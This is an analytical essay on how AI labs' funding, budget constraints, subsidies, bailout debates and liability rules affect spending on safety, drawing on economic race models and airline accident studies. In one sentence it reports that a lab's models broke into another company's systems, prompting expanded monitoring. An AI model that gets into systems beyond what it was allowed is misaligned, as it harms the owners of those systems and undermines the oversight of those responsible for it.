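Labs that can raise money easily don't have a fixed budget. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that each buy as much compute as they find worthwhile and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of all labs' total performance. If *σ* is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, *d* is the lab's loss from a disaster and the prize is worth 1, the lab's payoff is *σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* minus what it spends on compute.

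The effect of cheaper compute depends on how quickly additional compute improves performance and safety. Performance grows with performance compute to the power *β*. The odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster grow with safety compute to the power *α*. They shrink with performance to the power *θ* because more capable systems are harder to make safe. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies these odds by 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*. Jensen and colleagues find that when labs are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

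Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a lab starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of four to one. Doubling all its compute lowers that chance to about 77% if *θ* is 1.5, but raises it to about 83% if *θ* is 0.5. A compute shortage therefore makes the industry safer at the higher value of *θ* and more dangerous at the lower one.

Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger, which suggests that cheap compute need not be harmful. But a chatbot's harmlessness is weak evidence about the safety of AGI. In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether money helps or harms safety when labs are identical depends on how the technology scales, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on the number of firms. An industry could therefore have few enough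 firms for money to help in one model and a value of *θ* that makes it harmful in the other.

Subsidising a single lab can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy can bring the risk as close to zero as one likes. The other labs become practically unable to compete, so the favoured lab can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. A moderate subsidy can raise the risk, because the lab uses it to improve performance while its rivals are still close enough to compete. The result for very large subsidies does not strictly hold if labs want powerful AI quickly for its own sake, and not just to beat a rival.

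The simpler example above also gives different results when only one lab gets the money. With six labs, a tenfold budget for all of them raises conditional risk from 27.4% to 29.1%, but the same increase for just one lab lowers it to 23.8%. The rich lab spends a smaller fraction on speed because it already has a good chance of winning, and although the five poorer labs spend a larger fraction, they win less often. So a fundraising boom that reaches every lab could do harm even if the same increase for a single lab would have helped.

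Jensen and colleagues find that whether it is best to subsidise the most careful lab depends on why it is careful. Suppose only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and one lab is more careful because it believes safety is harder to achieve. Subsidising that lab is better than subsidising its rival if their beliefs differ enough, because a rival that considers safety trivially easy will spend little on it however rich it becomes. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the more careful lab can backfire.

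If a lab is instead more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, subsidising its less careful rival often works better. The rival then has less reason to cut corners on safety, and the careful lab won't give up much safety to catch up. Subsidising the careful lab would lead the rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful lab may not be able to make up for the added danger.

These findings come from solving the model at many combinations of values, not from a general proof, and some depend on whether every lab can cause a disaster or only the winner. Still, they undermine the common argument that a lab's good intentions are enough to make funding it good for safety, because its rivals' response can outweigh what the lab itself does.

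### Whether outside money replaces a lab's own

Another worry is that money a donor or government gives specifically for safety may replace money the lab would have spent itself. A lab spends on safety until another dollar no longer pays for itself in happier customers, fewer accidents or less trouble with regulators. Suppose it reaches that point at $500 million a year. If a foundation pays for $50 million of the same work, the lab needs to spend only $450 million to reach the same total. It then has another $50 million to spend on anything, including capability research.

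Public opinion could also produce this effect. Visible accidents make customers and governments demand more safety. Outside work that prevents small accidents may therefore reduce the pressure on labs to prepare for larger ones, so that safety spending falls back towards its old level.

Outside funding fully displaces a lab's own spending only if the lab would otherwise be willing to pay for the work itself. A lab would replace its own product testing with free product testing, but it can't save money on research it never planned to do, such as methods for verifying a treaty between governments. Displacement also stops once outside funding exceeds what the lab would have spent.

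The effect of a safety donation also depends on how easily the lab can raise money. A lab with abundant capital has already bought as much safety as it wants, so an outside dollar replaces one of its own. A lab whose budget is too small for its plans wants more of everything. In the three-lab example, each lab spends a quarter of its budget on speed at any budget size, so giving each a dollar for safety ends up adding 25 cents to speed and 75 cents to safety. The donation displaces only part of the lab's own safety spending, so it does more for safety at a poor lab than at a rich one.

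In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research yielded 25% more knowledge per month and labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the higher yields Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. When a rule forces every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to 53.6%.

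Safety progress made outside the labs can make a race less dangerous without giving the labs a reason to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose systems become dangerous only when they get ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do. Even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, there is an equilibrium in which both race at full speed.

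There is little evidence from real labs. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is consistent with the idea that a lab's incentives determine its safety effort, but also with the simpler explanation that OpenAI learned its models were more dangerous than it had thought. A direct test would compare a lab's own safety spending before and after an outside grant, which can't be done with a single week's figure from Anthropic. A grant could plausibly replace all of a rich lab's own spending on safety work that helps sell its products, but the argument is much weaker for research with no commercial use.

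### Policies that change the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can improve welfare, but only in some circumstances. The most direct is consolidation. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, total speed and conditional risk both rise. In the simple example, dividing the six labs' original pool between two labs would lower conditional risk from 27.4% to 22.7% and reduce total speed by about a sixth. Consolidation also has drawbacks that a race model leaves out, such as higher prices and more power in fewer hands.

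The effect of limiting resources depends on the number of labs. A 90% budget cut imposed by a government would reverse the changes in the table above. An industry with six labs would become slower and safer, while one with two would become slower but somewhat more dangerous once it reached AGI. Dziuda therefore favours combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pay for safety as well as new capabilities. Restricting money or chips without considering the number of labs could make AGI less safe, though a government that mainly wanted to delay AGI might accept that.

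A firm can also help by credibly committing to more safety and less speed. Its competitors should then slow down too, which can leave every firm better off, according to UChicago Harris. Gan is less optimistic about a lab acting alone. If the race starts even, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is large enough. With three labs, it must be worth more than three times what every lab keeps regardless of who wins, and with four labs, more than eight times. Below that threshold, rivals speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at the three-lab threshold, where a small slowdown by one lab produces no response.

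A commitment also does little if rivals can't see whether the firm is keeping it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each like to stop once the danger is high enough, provided the other stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a fixed level of technology. If the news arrives very slowly, the firms can race forever in equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. Even with faster news, each firm is tempted to wait until it knows the other has stopped. Outside monitoring of labs is therefore valuable regardless of how much they spend on safety.

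Another option is a public lab that puts safety first, which could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private labs to be more careful. The simple example suggests that the second benefit depends on the number of labs. Suppose a public lab that never causes a catastrophe joins the race. When the number of labs is above the critical number, private labs expect to lose from AGI, so a possible safe winner improves their prospects and they spend less on speed. When it is below, the public lab mainly reduces their chance of winning a prize they expect to profit from, so they spend more on speed. Conditional risk may still fall, because the public lab will sometimes win.

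Publication could also slow a race. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, each bears the full danger its research adds, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication is delayed, covers only part of a lab's work and also informs foreign rivals. The plan would also be hard to finance, since investors would have little reason to pay for a lead that disappears immediately.

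### Customers and investors

These models treat safety mainly as something that slows a lab down. Some safety work also attracts customers, but only when it addresses dangers they can see. Jensen and colleagues allow for this by letting *θ* be low or even negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed. In the simple example, suppose that raising the fraction spent on speed by 1% costs a lab 0.5% of its budget because some customers leave for a safer product. The critical number of labs then rises from three to five, so more money would lower conditional risk with more labs competing than before.

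Customers also use compute that a lab could use for safety. Gan's paper on compute allocation compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. At the baseline limit on lost services, taking it only from customers brings the chance of catastrophe within one percentage point of the chance under the best rule he tested that also cuts research. A lab can therefore raise the share of compute it uses for safety without slowing its research, but it loses revenue, and a lab short of money may find that harder than delaying a model.

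The most important thing these models leave out about the effect of capital is that budgets depend on progress. In the models, a lab's resources, or the price it pays for them, are set before it decides how fast to go. In practice, investors respond to results, so a lab that releases a better model can raise more money, while one that slows down may have more trouble completing its next funding round. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with the push for safety.

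Suppose investors reward speed in the three-lab example, so that a lab that raises the fraction it spends on speed by 1% gets a budget 1% larger. Each dollar moved to speed now brings in more money as well as a better chance of winning. Conditional risk rises from 25% to about 36%, and the critical number falls from three to two, so three labs are now too many. A tenfold increase in their budgets, which left conditional risk unchanged before, now raises it further, to about 39%. The conditions investors attach to money can therefore matter more than the amount. Here, making funding depend on speed adds 11 percentage points to the risk, more than three times as much as the tenfold budget increase that follows.

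## Whether easy refinancing weakens discipline

A lab's spending depends on how much money it has and on what its managers expect to happen if the money runs out. If they expect someone to always cover the lab's losses, they have less reason to drop a project that is going badly. Economists call this expectation a soft budget constraint. Under a hard budget constraint, a firm that cannot cover its costs expects to close or shrink.

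The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea around 1980 to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies were so wasteful. These firms had formal budgets, but the state covered their losses through subsidies, tax relief or new loans, so no manager seriously feared bankruptcy. Firms therefore gave little weight to profit and asked for more investment than they could use well.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender who cares only about profit can end up refinancing bad projects. Most earlier explanations of such refinancing were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment.

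### Why a lender pays twice

In their model, a firm knows from the start whether its project is good or poor, but the lender finds out only after paying for the first stage. A good project needs one stage and a poor one needs two. Suppose each stage costs 100 and a poor project returns 150 once it is finished, for an overall loss of 50. After the first 100 is spent, the lender can either stop and get nothing back, or pay another 100 and receive 150. Continuing leaves the lender 50 better off than stopping, so a sensible lender continues.

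The firm can work this out too, so a threat to stop funding isn't credible. Suppose the people running the firm gain 10 in pay and reputation if the project is finished, and lose 10 if the lender stops it halfway. They would never start a poor project if they expected the lender to stop it, but they expect the lender to continue, so they start. A contract clause that forbids refinancing doesn't help, because both sides would prefer to drop it once the project needs more money.

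The lender makes the first loan because it can't tell good projects from poor ones. If a good project returns 130, the lender gains 30 on each good project and loses 50 on each poor one, so it makes money as long as more than 62.5% of projects are good. It can therefore profit overall while funding poor projects it would have refused if it could have identified them.

Dispersed lenders can make the threat to stop credible. Suppose the first lender has only 100, so a second lender has to pay for the second stage. The first lender can make the finished project more valuable by supervising the firm closely, but the second can't see how closely it did so. Let *a* be the chance that the finished project pays off, *P* the payoff, and *c*(*a*) the cost of the supervision needed to reach that chance. A lender that owns the whole project supervises until the payoff equals the cost of a little more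 supervision:

*P* = *c*′(*a*)

A second lender that expects a chance of *â* will want 100/*â* when the project pays off. The first lender now supervises only until:

*P* − 100/*â* = *c*′(*a*)

A lender that keeps less of what its supervision earns supervises less. Suppose this reduces the expected value of the finished project, after the cost of supervision, from 150 to 90. Spending another 100 to finish the project would then lose 10, so the lenders would stop. Because the firm knows this, it never starts the poor project.

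This discipline also discourages good projects that pay off slowly, because they too need a second round of money and dispersed lenders are reluctant to provide it. Capable firms respond by choosing quick, moderately profitable projects. Dewatripont and Maskin find that an economy can settle into having either small lenders and short projects or big lenders and long ones. The pattern with big lenders can be better for everyone, even though those lenders also lose money on poor projects. Safety research may suffer like other slow work, since an outsider can't easily distinguish a five-year research programme that will succeed from one that will fail.

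### Spare cash and the case for debt

Some firms earn so much that they don't need lenders. The economist Michael Jensen (not the Jensen who modelled compute subsidies) studied such firms in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He defined free cash flow as the cash a firm has left after funding every project worth more than it costs, allowing for the cost of capital. Shareholders would like to receive that money, but managers would often rather spend it, because a bigger firm gives them more power, higher pay and more promotions to hand out. Using the firm's own cash also spares them from explaining their plans to investors.

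Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left oil companies with plenty of cash just as falling consumption meant the industry needed to shrink. The companies still kept exploring. By the estimates Jensen cites, each dollar they spent on finding and recovering oil bought at most 90 cents' worth of reserves, and perhaps less than 60. They also bought businesses they knew little about, including a retailer (Mobil) and a maker of office equipment (Exxon). Jensen concedes that some of this was bad luck. But between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, so investors had doubts at the time.

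His remedy was debt. A company borrows, gives the money to its shareholders, and then owes fixed payments. Managers can cut a dividend, but if they miss a debt payment, the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. A firm with 100 a year in cash and only 60 worth of good projects could take on debt payments of 40 a year, which would leave no spare cash for its managers to waste.

This argument fits frontier labs poorly. Jensen thought debt would matter less for fast-growing firms with profitable projects and no free cash flow, because they regularly have to go back to investors for money and submit to their scrutiny. OpenAI is such a firm if its projects are profitable. Anthropic is harder to classify because its cash came mostly from investors rather than operations, but that cash still lets managers go longer before they have to ask for more. Alphabet once fit the argument best,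 because it could spend its search profits on whatever it liked, but its AI spending has since outgrown those profits.

Jensen's remedy works only if the company pays the borrowed money out to its shareholders. A lab that borrows to build data centres spends the money itself, so the loan at first increases what its managers can spend and restricts them only when the payments fall due. OpenAI's plan to borrow is therefore mainly a way to grow faster, though it may bring some discipline later.

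### Unprofitable work and dangerous work

Both theories are about projects that lose their backers' money. Under both, a project counts as good if it makes money by endangering other people and poor if it protects other people at the firm's expense. The invented projects below, which cost 100 each, show the problem.

| Project | Return to the lab | Effect on everyone else | Hard budget constraint | Soft budget constraint |
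|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful training run | 60 | 0 | Lab drops it | Lab may do it |
| Study of how models deceive | 20 | Gain of 200 | Lab drops it | Lab may do it |
| Release of a risky model | 150 | Loss of 200 | Lab does it | Lab does it |

The main objection to relying on tight money to make labs careful is that a hard budget constraint eliminates the safety study along with the waste and does not prevent the risky release. A soft constraint does not prevent the release either. It only leaves money for the study, which managers may not want to do.

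How much safety work a lab would cut is less clear. Ending all safety research would save little at Anthropic, where it took about 6% of research compute in the July snapshot. But it would also lose hardly any sales that quarter, whereas cutting the compute that serves customers would lose revenue immediately. A manager who needs savings by the end of the year would probably find safety research easier to cut.

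Discipline over the pace of spending is different from discipline over harm to others. A hard budget constraint provides the first kind by limiting how many chips a lab can buy this year. That probably delays more capable models, though in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model smaller budgets can also raise conditional risk when few firms are racing. Discipline over harm requires someone to make the lab pay for the danger it creates, for example through regulation or liability, though liability is weak against a company that is nearly bankrupt. The two kinds overlap when an accident would drive customers away. A lab on a hard budget has good reason to prevent such accidents, but no comparable reason to spend money preventing a catastrophe that would ruin its rivals and customers along with it.

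### Suppliers, parents and shareholders

The companies that sell compute to a lab are obvious candidates to refinance it, because they already own shares in some labs and have built or ordered capacity based on the labs' contracts. Those contracts can make a lab's budget constraint harder or softer, depending on who loses most when the lab can't pay.

A compute commitment works partly like debt in Jensen's theory. Suppose a lab earns 100 and has committed 60 of it to compute. If its revenue falls to 70, it has 10 left for salaries and everything else. But unlike a debt payment, which takes money away from managers, a compute payment buys them more compute. The contract keeps them from wasting that money on an unrelated business, such as an office-equipment maker, but it doesn't make them slow down. A lab that wanted to slow down next year would still have to pay for the compute.

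This could hurt or help safety work. Salaries for safety researchers come out of the 10, so they are at risk. But the lab would also have fewer customers using the chips it was already paying for, which would make safety experiments much cheaper than they are during today's shortage. Managers might just as easily use the idle chips for a larger training run.

A lab's commitment gives the supplier a reason to keep the lab in business. Suppose a lab still owes a cloud company $100 billion, and the cloud company could rent the same capacity to others for $70 billion if the lab closed. The cloud company would be better off putting up to $30 billion into the lab if that saved the whole contract. If rental prices halved, it could rent the capacity to others for only $35 billion, so it would be willing to put in up to $65 billion. Suppliers therefore have the strongest reason to rescue a lab when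 compute is plentiful and cheap. Labs are also most likely to need rescuing then, if the cause is weak demand for AI. But suppliers may be least able to afford a rescue at that point, and they might prefer to let the lab pay later.

One reason the number of suppliers matters is that each would like another to pay for the rescue. Dewatripont and Maskin's model leaves this out. The smaller of the seven suppliers that bought Anthropic's private stock could reasonably wait for Google to pay, since its chips and cloud services make up a large part of Anthropic's commitments. But Google has mixed motives, because Anthropic's failure would deprive it of a huge customer while also removing a rival to Google DeepMind.

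A parent company that owns a lab is closer to the single lender in the model. Alphabet can see what Google DeepMind is doing, keeps all the gains from supervising it well, and can pay for the second stage itself. If the model is a good guide, a threat to stop a half-finished project is weakest under this arrangement. The parent's own investors impose some limits, but they see results for the whole group and can't easily withhold money from the lab alone.

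Public shareholders are far more dispersed. Anthropic's shares soared on November 30, 2026 (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*), and a company whose share price is rising can raise a lot of money by selling new shares. If the price collapsed, new buyers would have to judge from outside whether the lab was a slow success or a failure, like Dewatripont and Maskin's second lender. OpenAI's difficulty in completing its autumn round suggests that refinancing is not automatic even now. Still, the round brought in billions of dollars, so the company is far from facing a hard budget constraint.

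### The dispute over a government backstop

The state is the remaining candidate, and the one Kornai had in mind. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the US government could help attract investment in AI infrastructure by guaranteeing loans. She used the word "backstop". According to Storyboard18, OpenAI then had about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure plans and commitments and about $20 billion in annual revenue.

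Friar explained that a government guarantee could make borrowing cheaper and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the fraction of an asset's value that a lender will finance. A company that wants a $10 billion data centre has to find $4 billion elsewhere at a ratio of 60%, but only $2 billion at 80%. Lenders would also have less reason to ask whether anyone needed the data centre, because the government would cover the loss if the borrower failed.

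After fierce criticism, Friar withdrew the remark within hours. According to ITPro, she wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and that she had meant that the private sector and government both had a part in building industrial capacity. The next day Sam Altman denied that OpenAI had or wanted guarantees for its data centres, and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Asianet Newsable reported that he did propose that the country consider a national reserve of computing power. Such a reserve would not have to be a bailout, but it could give labs a large buyer for capacity they had ordered and no longer wanted.

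Ryan Cooper, an editor at The American Prospect, thought the remark sounded like a "pre-bailout", which would pass the risk to the public before any crisis had happened. A guarantee signed in advance is more reliable than a hope of rescue, so it should have a larger effect on how much a lab borrows and builds. Cooper also doubted that OpenAI could ever earn enough to justify its plans, because rivals could copy its products cheaply. A year later, OpenAI's revenue was much higher, but so were its operating losses.

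Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is too big to fail in the way a bank can be, because it is essentially a group of talented people and its failure usefully sends them to other firms. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there would be no bailout, since the US had at least five major frontier companies and if one failed, others would take its place.

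That is persuasive if one lab fails through its own mistakes, but less so if demand for AI falls or investors lose confidence in the whole industry, because the other four would then be in trouble too. OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others had helped to prop up the stock market, as Egypt Independent noted, so its difficulties could spread well beyond AI. Albergotti also quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argued that public support is the natural conclusion if officials believe the race with China is existential.

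Hashim's point also explains why a government may find it harder than a bank to refuse more funding. Suppose finishing a project costs another 100 and returns 60. A private lender would refuse, but a government that values keeping up with China at 50 would count the return as 110 and pay. Dewatripont and Maskin likewise argue that a central lender pursuing the public good makes the soft budget problem worse. Sacks may have been sincere, but his statement described what the government preferred before any lab had failed.

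Opponents of a bailout have tried to make refusal more credible. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, called on Democrats to reject public money for the industry in advance and under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, similarly urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for help. A later Congress could ignore such promises, so there needs to be some penalty for breaking them. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, suggested a political one. They argued that Democrats could build a lasting majority if AI collapsed, but only if they refused to rescue the industry.

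Support can also take less visible forms, such as easier permits. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) described a bill before Congress as full of giveaways to the AI sector. Calling this a bailout stretches the word, because easier permits would lower building costs for successful and failing labs alike, whereas a soft budget constraint requires that a firm get help because it has lost money.

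### Public stakes and nationalisation

In 2026 the debate moved from lending to ownership. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and under a proposed Public Wealth Fund, OpenAI would have donated shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for this plan.

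Altman then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government and the public needed a stake in the technology, but he gave this as a reason for supporting regulation (clip posted by Rupar, 2026). In October Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, according to *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026). Trump was still noncommittal that month, telling TIME "I might," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and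 Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

Donated shares bring a lab no cash, so they don't refinance it, but they give the government more to lose if the lab fails. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion. That gives the government another reason to help the company in a crisis, though probably a weaker one than jobs or the race with China. The stake could also weaken discipline by making the government less willing to impose safety rules. If a rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose $6.25 billion on a 5% stake and $62.5 billion on the 50% stake that Sanders proposed. A government with voting shares could use them to demand more care, but it would lose money by doing so.

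The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders went further in August, proposing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the state take over the two labs if they fail financially. National labs under congressional oversight would develop the models, and public bodies resembling water or power utilities would run the data centres. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

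Under these terms the work continues but the owners lose, which could preserve discipline even when nobody believes the state will let a lab close. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, people don't start a poor project if they expect to lose 10 on it, whether it stops or the state takes it over and finishes it. The takeover need not be expensive either. US law requires "just compensation" for property the government seizes, which means the market price of the shares in the simplest case that *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes. Anthropic would cost $1.4 trillion at the valuation it sought before listing, but $140 billion after a 90% fall, when its investors would already have borne most of the loss.

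The plan is weaker when the state needs the people it wants to punish. Dewatripont and Maskin note that a threat to punish managers is not very credible if only they can finish the project. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft. Researchers facing a large pay cut could likewise threaten to leave a national lab, and the government might have to offer them much better terms.

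Nationalisation would also give Congress the influence over pace that investors have now. A public lab could pay for the study of deception in the table above, since the study would not have to earn money. Schneier and Sanders want a public lab to limit training runs according to their cost and benefit to the public, and to make useful AI instead of pursuing AGI. But a Congress that had rescued the labs to stay ahead of China would be more likely to tell them to work faster.

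## How a shortage of money affects safety

A lab that expects no rescue has to limit its spending to what it can fund, and safety is one place where it can save. Economists offer three reasons why a firm that is short of money may take less care. It can postpone safety spending without an immediate loss, its owners may gain from gambles when it is close to failing, and it may own too little to pay for the harm it could cause. These are different kinds of shortage, and a firm can have one without the others. For example, Anthropic has plenty of cash, but far less than it would need to pay for the damage a catastrophe could do.

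### Safety spending is easy to postpone

Much of workplace safety depends on routine work, such as replacing worn parts, training staff and taking faulty machines out of use until they are repaired. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that spending on this work pays off slowly, and that serious accidents are too rare for managers to show investors its benefits. A firm short of cash may therefore turn down safety work that would more than pay for itself in the long run. Companies also don't generally track their safety spending, so outsiders may not notice a cut.

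A shortage of money may affect only part of a company. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was very rich, but a head office can leave one plant short of money by giving it a tight budget. Similarly, OpenAI's managers left the Superalignment team short of compute while the company was growing.

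It is probably easier for an AI lab to postpone a study of how models deceive than for an airline to postpone engine repairs, because no customer is waiting for the study's results. That may be one reason technology companies cut responsible-AI teams in 2022 and 2023. Delay can also do more harm at a lab than at a factory. A factory that puts off a repair for a year still has the same machine, somewhat more worn, but a lab that puts off safety research for a year may have a much more capable model by the time it starts.

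### Gambling when failure is near

Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but don't have to pay its debts. This protection gives the owners of a failing firm a reason to take risks that would otherwise be foolish.

Suppose a lab must repay $12 billion next year. If it finishes testing its new model before release, it will have $11 billion by then, all of which will go to the lenders. If it releases the model untested, it has a 30% chance of ending up with $20 billion and a 70% chance of having an accident that leaves it with $4 billion. Releasing the model untested leaves the lab with $8.8 billion on average, $2.2 billion less than waiting. But the owners get nothing if the lab waits, while an untested release gives them a 30% chance of keeping $8 billion after the debt is repaid, which is worth $2.4 billion on average.

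With only $2 billion of debt, the same owners would test the model before releasing it. They would keep $9 billion that way, compared with an average of $6.8 billion if they released it early.

A lab can get into this position without borrowing from a bank, because its compute commitments work much like debt. None of the leading labs seems close to it. Even OpenAI's owners still have a lot to lose, though that would change if its valuation collapsed while its commitments remained.

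Some airlines may have gambled in this way. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. If debt mattered only because it left less cash for maintenance, it should have affected accidents at solvent airlines too.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Even a solvent firm may not have enough assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the full damages a court ordered. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the company may build the plant anyway because it can't lose more than $100 million.

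In Shavell's model, a firm takes care that costs it *x*, and an accident that does harm *L* happens with probability *p*(*x*). Society is best off if the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

The firm should therefore add care until another dollar of it prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. But a firm with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*. If it cares only about its average result, it minimises:

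*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

The firm ignores the part of any harm that exceeds the value of its assets, so it takes too little care. It takes less care the fewer assets it has, and none if it has very few.

Suppose an AI lab has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $0.5 billion precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution prevents $1 billion of harm on average, so the lab should take it. But a lab can't pay more in damages than it owns, so a lab with $2 billion of assets would save only $20 million in expected liability and would decline. A lab with $80 billion would save $800 million and would take the precaution. A lab with $50 billion would break even.

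This assumes strict liability, under which a firm must pay for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires this precaution, a lab that takes it can't be liable, so it saves 2% of its assets instead of 1%. A lab then needs only $25 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost.

| Lab's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the lab pay $500 million for the precaution? |
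|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $20m | $40m | No |
| $30bn | $300m | $600m | Only under negligence |
| $80bn | $800m | $1.6bn | Yes |

Shavell finds that negligence rules generally reduce the problem in this way. But a court has to know what proper care is before it can apply a negligence rule, and proper care is much less clear for a frontier model than for a chemical plant. A negligence rule also gives firms too little reason to avoid a dangerous activity altogether, since a careful firm pays for none of the harm it does.

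In this example, a lab that raises more capital becomes more careful. But if the harm far exceeds any lab's assets, even a rich lab will spend too little on preventing it. If the harm were $10 trillion, cutting its chance from 2% to 1% would be worth $100 billion to society. The lab with $80 billion would still pay no more than $800 million for that reduction, and a lab with $1 trillion would pay no more than $10 billion. Even the richer lab would refuse a $20 billion precaution that was worth five times its cost. Nobody could sue over a catastrophe that killed everyone, so liability would give a lab no incentive to prevent one.

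A disaster could also cost a lab's owners money without a lawsuit, by destroying the business. If a disaster would wipe out the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought before it listed, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $14 billion to shareholders. High valuations therefore give labs a reason to be careful. But they also make winning the race more valuable, which speeds labs up in Gan's model, so their overall effect on care is unclear.

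One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which makes a firm pay in advance for the full expected harm. Firms with few assets have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends 70% of the premium on losses they could never have paid. But insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, the firm no longer risks its own assets and may take less care than before. An insurer can check whether a factory has installed a safety device but would struggle to judge whether a lab has tested a model for deception.

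Another option is to ban firms with too few assets from the activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms that ought to take part. For example, a chemical company might be able to pay for the $100,000 of harm its plant is expected to cause, but not the millions that a rare accident would cost. Excluding some AI labs could be partly useful, because conditional risk is lower with fewer racing labs in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Safety regulation applies before an accident, whatever a firm owns, but its effectiveness is limited by how well the regulator understands the danger.

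### Profits, debt and accidents

Airlines are good for studying the link between money and safety because they can hardly hide an accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She allowed for differences in routes and experience, and for the general improvement in air safety over time.

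Airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines had good managers who achieved both profits and safety.

The link was strongest at small airlines, where Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin went with about 16% to 21% fewer accidents. She found no clear effect at large airlines. There were too few accidents to prove that the two groups differed, but reports of less serious hazards from 1981 to 1986 showed a clear difference. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may leave them less freedom to cut safety.

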